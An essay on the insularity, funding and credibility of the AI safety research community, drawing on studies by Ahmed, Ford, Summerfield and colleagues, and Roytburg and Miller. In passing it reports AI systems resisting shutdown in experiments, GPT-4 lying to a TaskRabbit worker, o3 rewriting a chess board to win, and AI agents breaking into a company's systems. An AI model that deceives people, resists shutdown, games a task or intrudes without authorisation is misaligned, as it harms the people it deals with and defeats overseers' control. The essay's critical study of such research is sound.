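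The project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to AI safety through his FTX Future Fund. In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said the team started by looking at that fund. She had met members of the community for years as a graduate student at Berkeley and wanted to see what sudden wealth would do to a small, close-knit group. FTX went bankrupt in November 2022 and the fund closed, but the community kept growing.

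Ahmed and colleagues describe four mechanisms that hold the community together and spread its ideas:

- Online community-building: forums and careers advice help to turn an interest into a job. A student might read *Superintelligence* with a campus group, join a forum, and then find work through the 80,000 Hours job board.
- Forecasting: predictions about advanced AI turn a worry into a number that journalists and officials can repeat.
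- Research papers: authors often post work on forums without peer review, and others quickly build on it because they think the problem is urgent.
- Prize competitions: a sponsor sets a question and judges the answers, so outsiders who want the prize have a reason to learn the sponsor's way of framing the problem.

Each of these makes the others more effective. For example, a forecast of imminent danger makes a career in safety seem more urgent, and the people who choose it write the next papers.

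The study is good evidence that these channels exist and that someone could go from first interest to a full-time job while hearing mostly from people who agree with one another. It can't show how many people do so. Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community in depth and did not compare it with others, so they can't say whether it is more closed than string theory or development economics. Starting with a donor's grants also makes researchers likely to find people with ties to donors.

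Explaining how a belief spread cannot settle whether it is true. Ahmed suggested in 2024 that policymakers were losing time to a "fully speculative" debate. That description has become hard to defend since AI agents broke into another company's systems without authorisation, though the break-in was far from a takeover.

Ahmed explains in Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the FTX Future Fund sometimes paid for computer science professors to take a semester off teaching, and that they treated this as an ordinary grant without asking about the ideas behind it. Her observation supports both sides. Professors who knew so little about their donor's beliefs were probably not adjusting their conclusions to suit them, but they could hardly have warned anyone about a tie whose significance they had not noticed.

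Ahmed openly criticizes the community, though she told Overthink that most of the people she had interviewed were "very earnest". She also said that the community's philanthropies had "spun up" grant money at the US National Science Foundation (NSF), in pools of about $20 million. This overstates their control, because the NSF chose who received the grants.

The study appeared in a special issue of the journal *First Monday* on AI and power. Its editors told Hendrix that they had gathered papers that were struggling to find a publisher, partly because earlier reviewers thought the papers generalised too much about people. They also said that the contributors reviewed one another's work. A defender of AI safety could fairly reply that this study, too, was reviewed by sympathetic colleagues.

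### Speed at the cost of inherited trust

*The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late 2025 article by Celia Ford in Transformer, criticises the field as insular. It discloses that Transformer's main funder is Coefficient Giving. The criticism is somewhat more credible because it goes against the outlet's financial interest, although a publication in that position also benefits from showing that it can criticise people close to its funder.

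Ford explains that researchers had good reasons to leave or avoid universities. An academic department can't afford the computing power to train a leading model, and its researchers often lack full access to the models that companies build. Academic publishing is also slow. Marius Hobbhahn, who now runs the nonprofit Apollo Research, told her that three months in advanced AI is like three years in the rest of the world. Someone who expects human-level AI within two years may not want to spend several months on a journal article.

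Hiring acquaintances also saves time. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who was hiring for a new team, said that he had to vet strangers but could just message someone he knew. Over many hires, this favours people who already live near each other, read the same forums and share friends. Similarly, people who work on alignment professionally must still earn "significant trust" from existing members before they can join the Alignment Forum.

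Ford argues that people in such a group can mistake agreement for truth. Her main example is mechanistic interpretability, which tries to trace a neural network's exact steps. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, called enthusiasm for the field "misguided" and attributed that enthusiasm to Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them. Academics who study language processing complained that newcomers kept rediscovering existing methods. But professors also had reasons to join in. Harvard researcher Naomi Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students needed advisers, funders needed people to fund, and there was free pizza.

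Saphra's comparison with religious recruiters describes how academics reacted to the community. It explains why a good argument from a forum could fail to persuade a professor who would have listened to it from a colleague, but it doesn't show that the community behaves like a sect.

### The comparison with ape-language research

Ford's most pointed evidence comes from scientists who work on AI safety. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines claims that AI models are already "scheming", meaning secretly and strategically pursuing goals their developers did not intend. Its twelve authors all worked at the UK's AI Security Institute. The paper compares research on scheming to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

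Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a young chimpanzee called Washoe in a trailer, dressed her, and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people took this as evidence that she could combine words to express a new idea. The researchers were fond of their animals, stood to become famous if they were right, and recorded mainly the most impressive moments. They did not work out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

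Herbert Terrace, a Columbia psychologist, began as an enthusiast. He named his chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky and hoped to take him to Africa as an interpreter. When Terrace systematically reviewed recordings of the sessions, he found that the trainers had unknowingly been prompting Nim, and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs of repeated begging for an orange. After he published his results, funders withdrew from the whole field.

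Summerfield and colleagues find similar weaknesses in the research on scheming, including a reliance on anecdote. In one famous story, GPT-4 tried to hire a worker on TaskRabbit to solve a CAPTCHA and lied about being blind to persuade them. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit, and a researcher had to browse the site because the model could not.

Another weakness is the lack of proper comparisons. In one kind of experiment, researchers tell a model to finish a task at all costs and also to shut itself down, then report that it sometimes resists shutdown. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model might waver just as much between two contradictory instructions about which dessert to recommend. If it did, the experiment would have measured confusion, which only the shutdown scenario made alarming. They also object to words such as "pretending", which assume that a model has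 a true self to conceal. One well-known paper used forms of "pretending" 137 times.

Summerfield and colleagues connect these problems to the community's social structure. Most of the papers came from a small, overlapping set of authors in a "tight-knit community" that expected very powerful AI soon. As far as they could tell, none of the main studies had yet passed formal peer review. Authors who sincerely fear rogue AI may be too quick to see evidence of it, and reviewers who share the fear may not notice the mistake.

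Summerfield and colleagues say they want better evidence because they take the risks seriously. They accept some results, including the finding that OpenAI's o3 model tried to rewrite the board in 74% of its chess games against a stronger program. Their analogy with apes is limited because AI models, unlike apes, became more capable from one year to the next. Misbehaviour outside scripted experiments has also since become easier to find. Their criticisms of particular experiments still stand, because later evidence of misbehaviour doesn't make up for a missing control.

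### The split between safety and ethics

The academics best placed to check the AI safety community's claims about society often work in a rival field, AI ethics. AI ethics researchers study harms that AI systems already cause, such as bias in hiring software, and tend to ask who holds power over a system as well as whether it works. Some of them argue that talk of extinction takes money and attention from people whom AI is hurting now. Some safety researchers reply that calls for justice are too vague for an engineer to implement.

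Roytburg and Miller tried to measure how separate AI safety and AI ethics are. They identified 6,442 papers on either subject at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of the links joined two people in the same field. Their figures imply that about half would have done so if people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

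This result probably exaggerates the separation. Roytburg and Miller label authors by the papers they write, and co-authors share at least one paper, which makes their labels more alike. Someone who has written only safety papers cannot, by definition, have co-authored a paper with someone who has written only ethics papers. Part of the 83.1% would therefore appear even if the two fields were on good terms. Also, 51% of the authors in the network had used vocabulary from both fields.

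They also conclude that contact between the fields depends on a few well-connected people, because the top 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest routes between the two sides. But the figure was still 53% when they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, so most of this pattern has nothing to do with the division between the fields. Counting how many people on the other side a researcher can reach through chains of co-authors gives a fairer sign of distance. Five steps connected 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher, compared with 21.5% under random labels, which is a real but modest gap.

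Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the topics of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. Ethics researchers concentrated on injustice and present harms, while safety researchers concentrated on anticipating the risks of more capable systems. Both were concerned about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance. The comparison depends on how the papers were selected. The ethics papers came from the field's two main conferences, but safety had no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so its papers came from an earlier collection and the publications of selected laboratories and individuals.

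This difference helps explain how the split hurts credibility. Ethics researchers already have university posts, journals and conferences, and other academics often ask them what to make of AI risk. Émile Torres, who worked on AI safety before becoming a critic, told Hendrix that the field emerged from a group of techno-utopian ideologies. A sociologist who hears this from a colleague may dismiss the field's experiments along with the ideology. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh add that careless hostility confuses and alienates newcomers, who encounter the feud before the arguments. They also say that researchers who avoid each other tend to reinvent each other's concepts.

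Officials also receive conflicting advice about what "safety" means. *Contesting AI Safety* (Wang, 2024) compares the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which treated discrimination as a safety problem, with California's SB 1047, which focused on mass casualties and very large financial losses. A model could satisfy either standard and fail the other, so academics who study one kind of harm can truthfully tell a legislator that experts on the other have left out something important.

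### Replies to the charge

Defenders can point out that almost nobody else was willing to fund this work at first. US government agencies had little interest in alignment research, and Open Philanthropy knew of no other likely donor for Russell's centre. This counters the suspicion that donors crowded out a more diverse field, since hardly any field existed, but it doesn't make a group with one main donor any more independent today.

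The stronger reply, which Transformer readers made in comments on Ford's article, is that the community has changed. One thought the article was a few years out of date, because training organisations now recruit outside effective altruism and BlueDot pays for LinkedIn advertisements. Another said that most MATS scholars publish at mainstream conferences, and cited the British government's efforts to involve traditional academics. The conference counts support them, since most safety papers now have no visible connection to the community.

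Public money is also becoming more important, but not all of it is independent of the older funders. OpenAI paid for part of the Alignment Project, for example. Bo and colleagues note that both this fund and an earlier OpenAI grant programme mainly supported technical work on alignment. The number of funders has therefore grown more than the range of topics the field studies.

A reader also doubted that universities would prove less insular in a fair comparison. Universities have closed circles too, and academics marry each other so often that the difficulty of finding two jobs in one place is known as the "two-body problem". The comparison is fair, but a group that asks governments to restrict a major industry should expect more scrutiny than an academic field with no such policy aims.

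Dependence on AI companies may be the more serious conflict. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer about an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers for unflattering implications. The researcher said that most comments from outside the research team concerned appearances, not accuracy, and that claims about how good AI would be faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. Some staff avoided topics they expected never to get permission to publish, and readers can't take into account papers that were never written.

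Biases from donor and company funding could partly offset each other if donors preferred alarming results and companies preferred reassuring ones. But the two groups' interests are not fully separate. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune pays for much of Coefficient Giving's work, has also invested in Anthropic. Bo and colleagues suggest that nonprofits could act as intermediaries between academics and companies, protecting research from commercial influence and arranging access to data. In AI safety, though, many of those nonprofits would depend on the same few donors.

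### A test of independence

Navaie recalls that the sociologist Robert Merton counted disinterestedness among the norms of science. Nobody can inspect a researcher's motives, so it is easier to ask what a funded researcher would lose by publishing the opposite finding. That finding might be that a feared behaviour is rare, for someone with a grant from a donor worried about AI, or that the company's own model is dangerous, for someone at an AI company.

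| Who has the unwelcome finding | What they could lose by publishing it |
|---|---|
| A tenured professor two years into a five-year grant | Perhaps the renewal, but not the job |
| A doctoral student on a donor's fellowship | Little at once, but perhaps a later job in a small field |
| A researcher at a nonprofit with one main donor | Perhaps the organisation's next grant |
| An academic who relies on a company for access to its models | The access, and any project that needs it |
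| An employee of an AI company | Permission to publish, and perhaps the job |

A commenter on Ford's article advised having several sources of income, which improves a researcher's position in every case, though applying for them takes time away from research. Fixed funding terms also help, because a donor who has already committed five years of money can't easily punish a researcher for a result in the second year.

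Some people in the field have passed versions of this test. Summerfield and colleagues criticised research on scheming while working for a government institute that takes the danger seriously and funds alignment research. Open Philanthropy published mostly unfavourable outside reviews of MIRI, which it then funded. Terrace is the most impressive case, since his finding helped to end the funding for his own field. The former OpenAI employee's account describes a failure, because staff there expected trouble before they had started the work.

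Individual cases can mislead, so it would be better to compare many papers. Independent readers who don't know who funded each paper could take experiments on a single question, such as how often models deceive their users, and record whether each result made the danger look larger or smaller. Suppose that 80% of 120 donor-funded papers reported a worrying result, compared with 65% of 400 papers without such funding (invented figures). Chance would very rarely produce so large a gap. The gap still might not reflect bias, because donors might have chosen researchers who were better at finding real problems. Other teams would therefore need to repeat some of the experiments.

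Such a comparison requires authors to disclose their funding. When Ahmed presented her study at Princeton, the psychologist Molly Crockett asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure like the one for research funded by the tobacco industry. Ahmed told Hendrix that she and her colleagues had instead seen people on forums advising each other not to mention a link to effective altruism. She did not say how common this was.

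Even a complete list of grants would not show the social pressures a researcher may face. Transformer describes people in the field who work, live and socialize together, mostly in London and the San Francisco Bay Area. For them, publishing a finding that contradicts the field's views could mean disappointing a partner or housemate.
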